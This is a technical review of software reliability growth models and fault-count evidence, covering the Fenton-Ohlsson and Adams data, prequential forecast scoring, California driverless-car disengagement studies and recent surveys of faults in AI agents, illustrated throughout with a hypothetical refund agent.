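Fenton and Neil reviewed many fault prediction studies and criticized the research for badly specified models and unsuitable data. They concluded that size and complexity alone could not predict faults accurately. They also noted that companies still pooled faults found in development with those found in use. Pooling might be harmless if the two counts were correlated.

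Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, compared the faults found before and after release in two releases of a telephone switching system. Their samples had 140 and 246 new or modified modules, with 1,669 and 3,646 faults. Testing before release found about 31 times as many faults as were found in the first year of use. Faults were concentrated in a few modules before release and in a few mostly different modules afterwards. Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, report that 93% of the pre-release faults in one of Fenton and Ohlsson's releases, and 77% in the other, were in modules that had no faults after release.

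On this evidence, Fenton and Neil called pre-release density "worse than nothing" as a measure of a module's quality. They reasoned that testers may find few faults in a module because they hardly tested it. Fenton and Ohlsson had no data on testing effort, so Fenton and Neil illustrated the idea with a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain quantities by probabilities. When they entered poor testing, a complex design and heavy use, the network gave a 75% probability of low fault density before release and a 63% probability of high failure density after it. The network shows that the explanation is coherent, but it is hardly independent evidence because some of its probabilities were subjective.

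Later studies found the opposite pattern. Andersson and Runeson (2007), in *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems*, repeated the analysis on three telecommunications projects, where only 36%, 29% and 13% of pre-release faults were in modules with none afterwards. In the five releases that Galinac Grbac and colleagues studied, the figure was between 2% and 26%, and modules with more faults before release tended to have more after it. (They counted only faults from tests at customers' sites as post-release, but adding faults from actual use could only lower the percentages.)

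"Worse than nothing" is too strong as a general rule, but Fenton and Neil were probably right about testing effort. Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite a team that saw the reversed pattern in one project but not in the next, with the same developers, languages and tools. The researchers who investigated attributed the difference to the amount of review and testing. If the refund agent's developers find twelve faults in the payment tool and one in the memory code, they need to know how much they tested each before they can conclude anything from the counts.

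### From faults to failures

Even a perfect forecast of the number of faults left after release would not give a failure rate. The best-known evidence is Adams's 1984 study of nine IBM products, which grouped faults by how long a typical user would run the program before each one caused a failure. *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) reprints the data and adds each group's share of the failures.

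| Average use per failure from one such fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

As the first section noted, removing a single five-year fault lowers the failure rate more than removing a hundred of the rarest faults. A program with 1,000 faults in these proportions would fail about 8.4 times a year. Repairing all 334 of the rarest faults would cut its defect density by a third but its failure rate by less than 1%. Repairing only the four most frequent would cut the failure rate by 30%, with almost no change in defect density.

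In each of the nine products, between 31% and 34% of the faults were in the rarest group. Despite this similarity, multiplying a product's fault count by an average failure rate per fault gives an unreliable estimate of how often the product fails. Across the nine products, 100 faults cause about 0.84 failures a year, but the figure for individual products ranges from 0.48 to 1.41. It depends heavily on a handful of frequent faults, whose share varies a good deal between products. Testing makes the estimate less reliable, because tests drawn from the operational profile tend to find the frequent faults first. Two programs with the same number of remaining faults can therefore have very different failure rates if one had much more testing.

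### Surveys of faults in agent software

Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, classified 3,864 bugs from the public issue trackers of three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. About 67% of the bugs kept a core function from working properly, and another 18% concerned usability or the user interface. Errors in configuration, integration or APIs (the interfaces through which programs call one another) caused 37.3% of the bugs. The most affected stages were tool invocation, with 37.6% of the bugs, and command execution, with 25%.

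Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, sampled 385 faults from 13,602 issues and code changes in 40 open-source projects. The largest group was infrastructure, with 155 faults, including 72 in software dependencies and installation. They classified 86 as "reasoning and control", but most of these were familiar programming problems, such as wrong model settings, outdated API calls and loops that did not stop. The symptom was strange behaviour by the agent itself, such as repeating steps or ignoring its assigned role, in only 24 cases, or 6.8% of those tabulated.

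The surveys cannot show that agents fail mainly because of their ordinary code, because their methods tend to exclude the model's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues do not count a model's inherent inaccuracies as bugs unless they are consistent, and note that users rarely report them. Shah and colleagues discarded reports that developers could not reproduce, and many intermittent model failures would look irreproducible. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026) labelled 1,268 posts and code snippets in *When Agents Fail*. Their "model bug" category covers requests that a model cannot fulfil, such as asking a chat model for an image, but none of their eleven categories clearly fits a capable model that chooses the wrong action.

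The refund agent's duplicate payments would fit easily into any of these surveys, but its failure to pay for a returned bundle item probably would not, since the code works and the payment goes out on the next run. Developers seem to notice this gap. When Shah and colleagues asked 145 practitioners about their fault classification, most said it covered the faults they had met, but some wanted it to include semantic failures, in which the output is well formed but wrong.

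The surveys also count each fault once, however often it causes a failure. A missing library that prevents the refund agent from starting inconveniences its developers but never causes a duplicate refund. It counts as much as the faulty retry in the payment tool, which caused half of all failures in the first section's example.

### The density of a learned component

One can calculate a defect density for the scaffold, but for the model it is hard to say what to divide the defect count by. A few hundred lines of code are enough to run a language model, and they are the same whether its training went well or badly, so faults per line cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one.

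Parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are a poor substitute for lines of code in measuring defect density. Nobody writes them one by one, and a single parameter is not right or wrong by itself. More lines give a programmer more chances to make mistakes, whereas larger models usually make fewer errors than smaller ones trained in the same way. Suppose a small model has a tenth as many parameters as a large one and fails on twice as many of the same 1,000 refund tasks. If each failed task counts as a fault, the small model's density is twenty times as high, although it fails only twice as often. Developers could also lower a model's density by adding parameters that have no effect on its output.

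Prompts are more like code because people write them and can count the lines. But a longer prompt is not necessarily more prone to error. An extra sentence explaining how to refund part of a bundle may well prevent failures. Counting defects is no easier than measuring size, since it is doubtful whether a learned component has discrete faults.

A company can use a regularity in defect density without a theory to explain it. Fenton and Ohlsson, for example, found that fault densities stayed roughly constant from one release to the next. Perhaps AI developers will find a similar regularity for models, but to establish it they would have to measure how often each successive model fails on representative tasks. That measurement would already give them the failure rate, for which the natural denominator is the number of tasks attempted.

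### What the counts can do for the scaffold

Fault counts still help developers decide where to look in the scaffold. Across the three telecommunications studies, the worst fifth of modules contained between 60% and 80% of the pre-release faults. Shah and colleagues found that mismatched data formats caused 28% of the faults in their sample and changes in outside software another 22%, so the points where components exchange data may be a good place to start. Counts can also reveal weak testing. If testing finds only a third of the usual number of faults in a new version of the payment tool, its developers should check whether they tested it as thoroughly as the last one before treating the drop as an improvement.

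A count can even put a ceiling on the failure rate, provided that the developers also test the agent under its operational profile. As in the previous section, a fault with rate φ adds φe^(−φ*t*) to the expected failure intensity after exposure *t*, if programmers remove it at its first failure. Very frequent faults will almost certainly be gone by then, and very rare ones hardly matter. The worst case lies in between, at φ = 1/*t*, where the fault adds 1/(e*t*). With *N* faults at the start of testing, the expected intensity is therefore at most

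*N*/(e*t*)

whatever their individual rates. If 33 faults remain in the scaffold after the reviews, then after 20,000 test tasks they will cause at most 33/(2.718 × 20) = 0.61 failures per 1,000 tasks on average. If the developers trusted the capture-recapture estimate of four, they would calculate a ceiling of 0.07, which is far too low. But the error is only proportional to the error in the count, and they could allow for it by doubling or even multiplying by ten. They don't have to choose between growth curves that disagree fifteenfold about the distant future.

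The ceiling assumes perfect repairs and an oracle that catches every failure. It covers only faults that were in the scaffold when testing began, so it doesn't include failures caused by a third-party library update after release. It also excludes the model's own mistakes, so any refunds that the model promises but fails to pay are in addition to the 0.61.

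## How accurately the models forecast failures in conventional software

The ceiling *N*/(e*t*) is only an upper limit on the failure rate. Reliability growth models forecast the rate itself, which is more useful if the forecasts are accurate. Researchers have checked their accuracy less often than one might expect. According to Shape of Code's *deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025), the early papers each proposed their own model and showed how closely it matched a few past failures. Derek Jones, who writes the blog, complained on a mailing list for safety engineers that he had found no paper comparing the predicted time to the next fault with the actual time. Littlewood replied in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (2025) that methods for making this comparison had been in print for about forty years.

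A good fit to past failures is weak evidence that a model will forecast well. Littlewood's model contains the Jelinski-Moranda model as a limiting case, so with well-chosen constants it always fits past failures at least as well, even on programs where it forecasts worse. A fair test is to make a forecast using only the failures up to some point, then compare it with what happened next. Repeating this after every failure produces a long series of forecasts and outcomes from one debugging record. Statisticians call this approach prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential".

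### Scoring a series of forecasts

Suppose the refund agent's developers refit a growth model after each failure. For the next five waits between failures, the model forecasts exponential distributions with means rising from 500 to 580 tasks. A cruder model assumes no growth in reliability and forecasts a mean of 300 tasks every time. The waits below are invented.

| Failure | Actual wait (tasks) | Growth model's mean | *u* for growth model | Likelihood ratio, constant to growth | Running product |
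| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60 | 500 | 0.11 | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| 2 | 420 | 520 | 0.55 | 0.96 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 150 | 540 | 0.24 | 1.44 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 250 | 560 | 0.36 | 1.27 | 2.70 |
| 5 | 700 | 580 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1.69 |

The *u* column gives the growth model's forecast probability that the wait would be no longer than the one that occurred. For the first failure, it is 1 − e^(−60/500), or 0.11. If the model's probabilities are right, *u* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so about half of the values should be below 0.5 and about a tenth below 0.1. A u-plot shows the proportion of *u* values at or below each number between 0 and 1. For a well-calibrated model, the plot stays close to the diagonal.

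Here three of the five values are at or below 0.36, and all five are at or below 0.70. The plot lies above the diagonal because failures arrived sooner than forecast, so the growth model looks too optimistic. The largest distance from the diagonal is 0.30, which could easily be due to chance with only five forecasts. The distance would have to exceed 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, whereas 0.19 would be enough with fifty forecasts.

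A u-plot evaluates one model at a time. A model that ignored the trend and gave the same broad distribution after every failure might look well calibrated over a whole record, but it would not help anyone decide when to release the software. Analysts compare two models with the prequential likelihood ratio. After each failure, they divide the probability density that one model gave to the observed wait by the density that the other gave, and they multiply these ratios as failures accumulate. If the product keeps rising, the model in the numerator is forecasting better.

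For the first wait, the constant model's density is e^(−60/300)/300, or 0.0027, and the growth model's is 0.0018, a ratio of 1.54. After four failures, the product of these ratios favours the constant model by 2.7 to 1. The fifth wait of 700 tasks, which was unlikely under the constant model, reduces this to 1.7 to 1. These odds are too weak to justify choosing either model. But the comparison is fairer than a comparison of fits, because each density was fixed before the failure happened, so extra constants give a model no automatic advantage.

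The u-plot can also improve the forecasts. *Recalibrating software reliability models* (Brocklehurst, Chan, Littlewood and Snell, 1990) describes the method. Suppose the growth model's next forecast has a mean of 600 tasks, which implies a 36% chance of a failure within 268 tasks. If three out of five past failures had arrived by the point where the model's forecast probability reached 36%, the recalibrated chance of a failure within 268 tasks is 60%. In general, if *F*(*x*) is the model's probability of a failure within *x* tasks and *G* is the height of the u-plot, the corrected probability is *G*(*F*(*x*)). With real data, analysts smooth the steps in *G* first.

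In simulations by Brocklehurst and colleagues, recalibration improved the forecasts in a large proportion of cases. Users can check whether it helps, because the corrected forecasts use only past data and can be scored with the same tools. Recalibration assumes that a model will keep making the same kind of error. If the model was too optimistic early in testing and too pessimistic later, the two errors may cancel in the u-plot, and recalibration will correct neither.

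These tools normally score forecasts of the next failure, and distant forecasts take much longer to check. The two curves in the earlier section, Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto, gave the refund agent the same failure intensity after 20,000 tasks. Suppose Musa-Okumoto is correct, and the developers freeze both forecasts and keep testing. Under the Goel-Okumoto forecast, the agent reaches its target of one failure in 2,000 tasks after another 26,000 tasks, but the true rate is then still about one in 1,000. At that point, the likelihood ratio will typically favour Musa-Okumoto by only about 6 to 1. After another 14,000 tasks the ratio will be several hundred to one, but the developers will have run 60,000 tasks in total, three times as many as they based the forecasts on.

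### No model wins consistently

Abdel-Ghaly, Chan and Littlewood (1986), in *Evaluation of competing software reliability predictions*, observed that different models could give very different answers about the same program. They offered ways to find the most suitable model for a particular program rather than looking for one that was best in general. Comparisons on real failure records from the same period found some forecasts quite good and others extremely poor, notably those from the Jelinski-Moranda model fitted by maximum likelihood.

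Later comparisons have not identified a single best model either. In 2012 Ullah, Morisio and Vetrò tested eight models on fifty sets of defect data. The Musa-Okumoto, Goel-Okumoto and inflection S-shaped models gave the best forecasts for industrial software, while the Gompertz and Yamada exponential models gave the best forecasts for open-source software. All eight models had fitted the open-source data, so fit would have given a team little basis for choosing among them.

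In *Empirical Evaluation of Defect Projection Models for Widely-Deployed Production Software Systems* (2004), Li, Shaw, Herbsleb and colleagues studied defects that users reported in 22 releases of four widely deployed systems, two commercial and two open-source. A Weibull curve, which can rise before it falls, fitted best in 16 of the 22 releases. The researchers then tried to forecast the curve for a new release by extrapolating its constants from earlier releases, using moving averages and exponential smoothing. In half of the experiments, these methods did worse than reusing the constants from the latest release. The type of curve was fairly dependable, but a forecast also requires the curve's constants, which were hard to predict.

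Littlewood regards most of the newer models as small tweaks that improved accuracy only very slightly, and agrees with Jones that published data remain scarce. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) notes that how realistic a model's assumptions seem has not proved a good guide to its accuracy, and that the model that has forecast best so far may lose its lead as more failures occur. It is sensible to run several models on the program's own failure record and keep scoring their forecasts. This requires many failures, but a program close to release should produce few.

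### Forecasting defects after release

*Software Reliability Growth Models* (Wood, 1996) reports some of the best results for forecasts about the period after release, which matter most to customers. Tandem, which made computers for businesses that needed continuous service, applied the models to parts of four releases over about four years. It used failures from system testing to predict how many defects would remain and compared the predictions with the defects found in the first year of use.

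| Release | Predicted remaining defects | Defects found in first year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 33 | 34 |
| 2 and 3 | 33 | 28 |
| 4 | 10 | 9 |

The errors are no larger than chance would produce if the expected numbers had been exactly right. Wood tried nine models, and the simple exponential one, Goel-Okumoto, was the most accurate and the most stable as new data came in. This model makes the crude assumption that all faults are equal, and it does badly in other comparisons. It may have done well here partly because the number of defects found in one year is easier to predict than a failure rate. Very rare faults, which the model overlooks, are unlikely to turn up in a year and so hardly affect the count.

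Other teams can learn only so much from this work because Tandem made three forecasts and had no fixed method. Wood writes that the data or the technique had to change for each release, and that releases 2 and 3 needed a special two-stage model. It is therefore hard to know how well any one procedure would predict failures in a fifth release.

The forecasts also covered only distinct defects that were serious enough for testers to report. Wood did not try to forecast customers' failure rate, arguing that hours of testing are hard to convert into hours of use. A defect count does not determine that rate, because ten remaining defects might cause a failure every few weeks or every few centuries, as the IBM data in the previous section showed. Tandem got credible results only when it measured exposure in processor time. Calendar time did not give credible results, and neither did the number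 of tests, because some suites ran a hundred tests in an hour while other tests took a day each. The refund agent's developers count tasks, so they should check that a typical task stays about the same size throughout the record.

Tandem wanted the forecasts to help it decide when to ship and how many people it would need to support customers afterwards. Practitioners' case for the models rests largely on decisions like these. Analysts working on the Space Shuttle's flight software, for example, considered using forecasts to move testing time from one module to another, with updates at major milestones to avoid disrupting the work too often. A forecast that is wrong by a third can still improve such a plan, and the team will soon notice the error and adjust. If the refund agent's developers expect 20 failures next month and get 30, they may have to work some extra hours.

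Using a growth model to tell customers or a regulator that the failure rate is below some figure is riskier than using it as a management tool. Zhao and colleagues, who applied growth models to driverless cars, consider them practical for management where failures are plentiful. But they argue that even an excellent forecasting record cannot give high confidence in the forecast made after the latest software change. That change may have broken the trend, perhaps badly, and a model fitted to earlier failures cannot reflect this until the next failure occurs. The argument also applies to conventional software. In their 2015 report on reliability growth in defence systems, the US National Academies were similarly cautious about extrapolating far beyond the test data.

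### Software that never stops changing

Tandem tested a release, shipped it and then observed how it performed. Many teams now change their software every day or week, so there is no final version to forecast. Yim's seven-year record of outages in machine learning services covers software like this. Outages became much less frequent after about the fortieth month and were relatively stable over the last three years. A model that assumes a fixed number of faults would have forecast a continuing decline towards zero.

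Yim tested how well 56 standard probability distributions fit the accumulation of outages over time. The exponential distribution, the basis of the simplest growth models, was not among the ten best fits. The two best, the beta and wrapped Cauchy distributions, each have two constants that control their shape. Yim concluded that models with one constant are too simple for software of this kind.

The conclusion is plausible, but these fits are not strong evidence for it. Yim did not fit the usual growth models or score their forecasts. The tests also could not separate the candidate distributions. The monthly test was so weak that a uniform distribution, which corresponds to outages arriving at a constant rate, passed easily (p = 0.98), while the daily test was so strict that even the best of the 56 distributions failed at the 5% level. If anything, the uniform distribution's good fit to the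 monthly data suggests that developers were adding causes of outages about as fast as they removed them.

The study's comparison of forecasting methods is more informative, although it did not include growth models. Each month for six years, Yim forecast the next month's outages with several methods, including TimesFM, a large model that Google trained on many kinds of time series. TimesFM had the smallest average error, but its error was only 1.3% smaller than that of a forecast using the average of the previous six months. Both were wrong by about 18% of a typical month's outages. Over the last two years, when the outages varied less, the average of the previous nine months had an error about 13% smaller than TimesFM's.

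Yim also forecast a full year of outages caused by experiments on the live service. The forecasts, made at the start of the year, missed the annual total by 2% to 9%, depending on the method. These figures make the methods look somewhat more accurate than they were, because the methods used the settings that had worked best over a two-year period that included the forecast year, and because monthly errors partly cancelled out in the total. The method that missed the annual total by 6% was about 40% too low in the second month.

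Forecasting with a moving average requires no theory of faults, only the assumption that the coming months will resemble recent ones, including in how often developers introduce new problems. For a service under continuous development, such a forecast is hard to beat over a month or so. It also gives the refund agent's developers a simple baseline. If a growth model cannot predict the agent's failure rate more accurately than the average of the past few months does, they have no reason to trust the model's longer-range predictions.

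### Reading a trend into a fitted curve

Besides forecasting a number, people use fitted curves to judge whether a program's failures have started to slow down. On a graph of cumulative failures, the curve bends upwards when failures are arriving faster and downwards when they are arriving more slowly. The point where the bend changes direction is called an inflection, and a manager might reasonably want to know whether testing has passed it.

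Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, uses data from an IBM program that failed 46 times in 21 days. Huynh fitted a curve, whose fault detection rate follows a logistic formula, to the 30 failures of the first 14 days. The curve bends upwards throughout those days, but when it is extended to day 21 without new data, it has an inflection at about day 14.55. This is because the formula has a finite limit, here about 99 failures, so a curve that starts by bending upwards must eventually start to level off.

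The curve predicted 19.1 failures for the last seven days, and 16 occurred. The forecast was respectable, but it does not confirm the inflection. Continuing the average rate of the first 14 days would have predicted 15. The program failed slightly more often in the third week (2.3 times a day, compared with 2.1 before), so there was no sign yet that failures were becoming less frequent.

The number of inflections also depends on the formula. Over the full 21 days, the fitted Goel-Okumoto curve has none, the delayed S-shaped and logistic curves have one each, and a more flexible combination of formulas has two.

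Huynh's audit is a program that checks such statements about a curve. Given 174 valid artificial examples, it certified the number of inflections in 169 and returned no answer for the other five. Every certified answer agreed with an independent calculation. Huynh also tested whether fitted curves have the same shape as the trends that produced the failures, by simulating 1,000 failure histories from known trends and fitting curves to them. In 355 cases, the fitted curve had a different number of inflections from the true trend, even though the program had classified the curve correctly.

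A statistical margin of error does not always solve this problem. Huynh tested a procedure that reports every number of inflections compatible with the data, and it often reported more than one. In one group of 200 histories, where the true trend had its inflection near the edge of the observed period, the procedure gave a single number 22 times and was wrong in 11 of them. Huynh chose these trends to be difficult, and other procedures might do better, so the figure is not an error rate for ordinary projects. The result still matters because a team deciding whether to stop testing would look for an inflection at the end of the record.

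Curves with the same shape can still give different forecasts. Huynh refitted curves to the IBM record and two telecommunications records, forcing two of the constants to be equal. This changed the number of inflections in 6 of 18 comparisons but moved the forecast by more than 5% in 17.

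## Tests of the models on driverless cars and AI agents

Most of the evidence in the previous section comes from hand-written programs. To find out whether growth models work on systems with learned components, researchers have mainly studied driverless cars. A driverless car combines a lot of ordinary code with trained models, which it needs for core tasks such as recognising other road users, and its developers keep changing both while they test it. Driverless cars differ from language-model agents, but they have a public record of both failures and exposure, which agents lack.

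### California's disengagement reports

Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles has run a programme in which companies test driverless cars on public roads with a person in the driver's seat. A disengagement occurs when the car leaves autonomous mode, either because its systems signal that they cannot continue safely or because the driver decides to take over. Every year, companies must report their disengagements and the distance each car drove each month.

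Hardly any comparable data are public. In *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*, Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) give several reasons. AI developers have paid more attention to accuracy and speed than to reliability, universities lack the facilities to run similar tests, and companies treat their failure data as proprietary. Zheng and colleagues set up DR-AIR, a repository that distributes a cleaned version of the California records.

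A disengagement doesn't always mean the car would have crashed, because cautious drivers take over when it would have coped. Inattentive drivers may also miss a dangerous manoeuvre. In *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025) counted both disengagements and crashes for Waymo's cars in San Francisco that had no driver on board. Up to February 2024, these cars had driven 1.24 million miles with 14 disengagements and 21 crashes. In most of the crashes, another vehicle hit the car after it had stopped in traffic, and the researchers blamed the driverless car for only five of the 21.

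Disengagement and accident rates need not move together either. Merkel cites an earlier analysis in which Waymo's cars had accidents at a constant rate per mile up to 2017, although disengagements had become much rarer. One explanation is that safety drivers had been preventing accidents all along. Zhao and colleagues add that as a car improves, its driver may come to trust it and intervene less readily. The driver is in effect the test's oracle, so the standard for what counts as a failure may loosen during the test. A company that expects regulators to judge it by disengagements also has a reason to tell its drivers not to intervene in marginal cases.

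The disengagement rate is still a reasonable thing to forecast. It just isn't the rate that passengers care about most.

### Forecasts for Waymo and Cruise

Merkel used the records of the two companies that had driven furthest in California by the end of 2017: Waymo, with over 1.4 million miles, and Cruise, with about 141,000. Merkel first tested how well two curves, Musa-Okumoto and Gompertz, fitted each company's cumulative disengagements. The Gompertz curve starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. The standard error, roughly the typical gap between the curve and the data, was about 2.5 for Musa-Okumoto at both companies. For Gompertz it was 5.7 at Waymo and 7.6 at Cruise.

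Merkel then fitted the curves to the first two-thirds of the months and compared them with the full record. The fitting program could not find a plausible Gompertz curve for either company. Musa-Okumoto did quite well, with standard errors of 2.9 for Waymo and 2.8 for Cruise. It forecast too few disengagements for Waymo and too many for Cruise.

This is encouraging, but less so than the errors make it seem. The errors appear to cover the whole record, including the months Merkel used to fit the curve. Waymo also drove less in California towards the end, so its last third of months covered a smaller share of the distance and was easier to forecast. Merkel also did not compare the forecasts with a simple baseline, such as assuming that the latest disengagement rate would continue.

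California's mileage was also only part of the testing. Waymo had a private test track, ran large numbers of simulations and was moving road tests to Arizona, which did not require companies to disclose disengagements. Fixes from all this testing presumably reached the cars in California. Merkel suggests that simulations may mostly explore variations on problems first found on the road. If so, road distance would still be a fair measure of testing effort. The refund agent's developers would face the same question if they counted only real customers' tasks but also fixed problems found in simulated conversations.

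Zhao and colleagues ran a more demanding test on 528 Waymo disengagements over 51 months. After each disengagement, they used eight growth models to forecast the median distance to the next one. Most of the models were biased. Goel-Okumoto's forecasts were too optimistic, while those of Littlewood and Littlewood-Verrall were too pessimistic. Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated. Recalibration, which corrects a model using its past errors, removed much of the bias and brought the forecasts closer together, although Goel-Okumoto's were still more optimistic than the rest. After the 400th disengagement, Goel-Okumoto was also less accurate than the four other recalibrated models in the comparison.

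At the end of the record, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. If these distances are exponentially distributed, the mean is roughly 10,000 to 11,500 miles.

Waymo's data gave monthly totals, but the models needed the distance between one disengagement and the next. Zhao and colleagues therefore placed each month's disengagements at random along that month's mileage, and repeated this to see whether the results changed. An average month had about ten disengagements, so most of the distances they scored were randomly generated, at a rate that was constant within each month. The test still shows which models followed the trend in the real monthly totals. However, the models assume that disengagements don't come in clusters, and the test can't show whether that was true on the road.

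### Whether Waymo's cars improved after 2017

From December 2017, companies reported the date of each disengagement. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, used two years of these reports from four companies to model each car separately. For car *i* on day *t*, they wrote the disengagement intensity as

λᵢ(*t*) = λ₀(*t*) × *x*ᵢ(*t*)

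where *x*ᵢ(*t*) is the distance the car drove that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(*t*) is the rate per thousand miles on that date. In this model the rate depends on the calendar, not on how far the cars have driven in California. That makes sense if much of the improvement comes from simulation and from testing elsewhere.

Hong and colleagues fitted the Musa-Okumoto, Gompertz and Weibull curves for λ₀(*t*), and compared them by a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with extra constants. Gompertz did best for Waymo and Cruise, Weibull for Pony AI, and Musa-Okumoto for Zoox. The differences were often tiny; Waymo's three scores, for example, were within one point of each other, which is too close to choose between them. A spline, a flexible curve built from short pieces, beat the best of the three by 13 points for Waymo and 19 for Pony AI, so the actual rates rose and fell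 in ways that none of the standard curves could fit.

On the best standard curves, Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 disengagements per thousand miles to 0.05 over the two years, and Cruise's fell from 0.2 to 0.05. Zoox's stayed at about 0.6. Pony AI's seemed to fall from 10 to 0.1, but all its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about ten miles a day. Hong and colleagues fitted the curves to the whole period and held back no data to forecast, so they tested how well the curves describe disengagements but not how well they predict them.

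Pan and colleagues, who include Yili Hong, later returned to the same 479 disengagements with a simpler model. They added up each company's disengagements by month and assumed that the rate per mile changed by a constant proportion each month:

expected disengagements in month *t* = e^(α + β*t*) × miles driven

A negative β means that the cars are improving. If disengagements follow a Poisson process, the variance of each monthly count should equal its mean. The variance was close to the mean for Cruise and Zoox, about twice the mean for Waymo, and three times the mean for Pony AI. Excess variance makes a trend less certain, so Pan and colleagues multiplied each standard error by the square root of the ratio of variance to mean. The ranges in the last column use these corrected errors.

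| Company | Disengagements | Miles driven | Disengagements per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% range for monthly change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo | 224 | 2,710,000 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 1,279,000 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

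Cruise and Pony AI improved. Waymo may have improved too, but its results are also consistent with no change, because the estimated change in its disengagement rate over 24 months ranges from a 70% fall to a 28% rise. Waymo had the most disengagements of the four companies but the fewest per mile, so it would look like the worst if mileage were ignored.

The correction matters for any growth model that assumes a Poisson process, because its margins of error will be too narrow when failures cluster. In the earlier example, the refund agent failed 63 times in 20,000 tasks, and the Goel-Okumoto constant *b* was 0.05. If the failures are independent, the standard error of *b* is about 0.022, and the developers can just distinguish the improvement from chance. If the failures cluster, perhaps because a weekend promotion confuses the agent, and the variance doubles as it did for Waymo, the standard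 error rises to 0.032 and the improvement is no longer clear. The developers would typically need about 24,000 tasks to detect it, compared with 18,000 if the failures were independent.

### Disengagements blamed on software and on perception

An overall disengagement rate could hide a difference between ordinary code and learned components. If repairs work well on code but poorly on trained models, code failures should decline while model failures persist. Of the studies covered here, only the one by Jäger and colleagues bears directly on this. They analysed Waymo cars with test drivers in San Francisco and separated disengagements that the company attributed to a "software discrepancy" from those attributed to a "perception discrepancy", meaning that the car's sensing system had not detected an object accurately.

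For software, they followed cars that entered service between December 2020 and November 2021. The rate of disengagements rose for about six months and then fell. They fitted a power law, which can only rise, fall or stay level throughout, but the fit was so poor that they ruled out using it for forecasts. They mentioned curves that can rise and then fall, such as the inverse Weibull, but did not fit one.

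The perception analysis covered cars that entered service between April 2019 and November 2022. After about 100 days, the rate of perception-related disengagements settled at about one per car every four years. Measured by distance, the rate increased for cars with high mileage, particularly above 18,000 miles.

The data are too weak to show that Waymo's engineers could repair its code but not its trained models. Waymo reported software discrepancies only between January 2021 and April 2022, and Jäger and colleagues chose their group of cars according to when the affected cars had started (they left out one affected car from 2018). In a group selected this way, the intensity was almost bound to rise and then fall. Repairs could explain the fall, but so could a change in how Waymo's staff classified causes. The reports also did not give software versions. Jäger and colleagues assumed that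 all the cars ran the same version and received updates together, so they could not link the fall to any particular repair.

The categories also don't separate code from learned components. Perception depends on cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with lasers) and trained models. Shared software does not age with one car's mileage, so an increase among the cars that have driven furthest might come from worn or dirty sensors, or from harder routes. The "software" category could also include trained models that decide how the car should move. The result is a good reason to record causes in more detail, but it does not show that learned components are hard to fix.

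Laboratory tests can isolate the learned component. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment by Faddi and others, who trained an image classifier, attacked it with deliberately altered images and counted its mistakes as they retrained it. Growth models tracked the mistakes better when they included the training settings and the mix of attacks. Accuracy could drop during retraining and later recover. Because the altered images were not a sample of normal use, the experiment gives little indication of how often a classifier would fail for ordinary users.

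In another study that Pan and colleagues describe, researchers injected errors into a simulated car's object detection and its estimate of its own position. Models that treated each module's errors as independent did worse than a model that let an error in one module trigger errors in another. An AI agent's errors can depend on each other in the same way, for example when it reads a wrong order record and then acts on it.

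### What exists for language-model agents

No published study appears to have fitted a reliability growth model to the failure log of a language-model agent under repair and then checked the growth model's forecasts, though several recent studies come close. Pan and colleagues say that such models could be applied to agents that use tools, but that the field records needed to do so are still missing.

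*Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) models an agent that a company repairs while it is in use. The model treats reliability as a hidden quantity that can rise or fall each week, with a separate value for each type of failure. Unlike a growth curve, it doesn't assume that reliability will improve. It estimates how fast reliability moves with and without the company's changes to the agent, which helps to separate the effect of repairs from other influences, such as a shift in the kinds of sessions. The model also accounts for how strictly each rater judges the sessions, because the recorded failure rate will rise if a strict rater replaces a lenient one, even if the agent has not changed.

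*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports on a personal assistant agent that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. Wu studied "silent" failures, which automated checks did not report to anyone in a usable form. The agent had 22 incidents in eight weeks, containing at least 28 separate silent failures, or about 3.5 a week. The failures kept appearing in new forms, at a roughly constant rate, even as Wu added rules and automatic scanners to prevent them. The Goel-Okumoto equations would give no positive *b* for a record like this, so the model would forecast no improvement.

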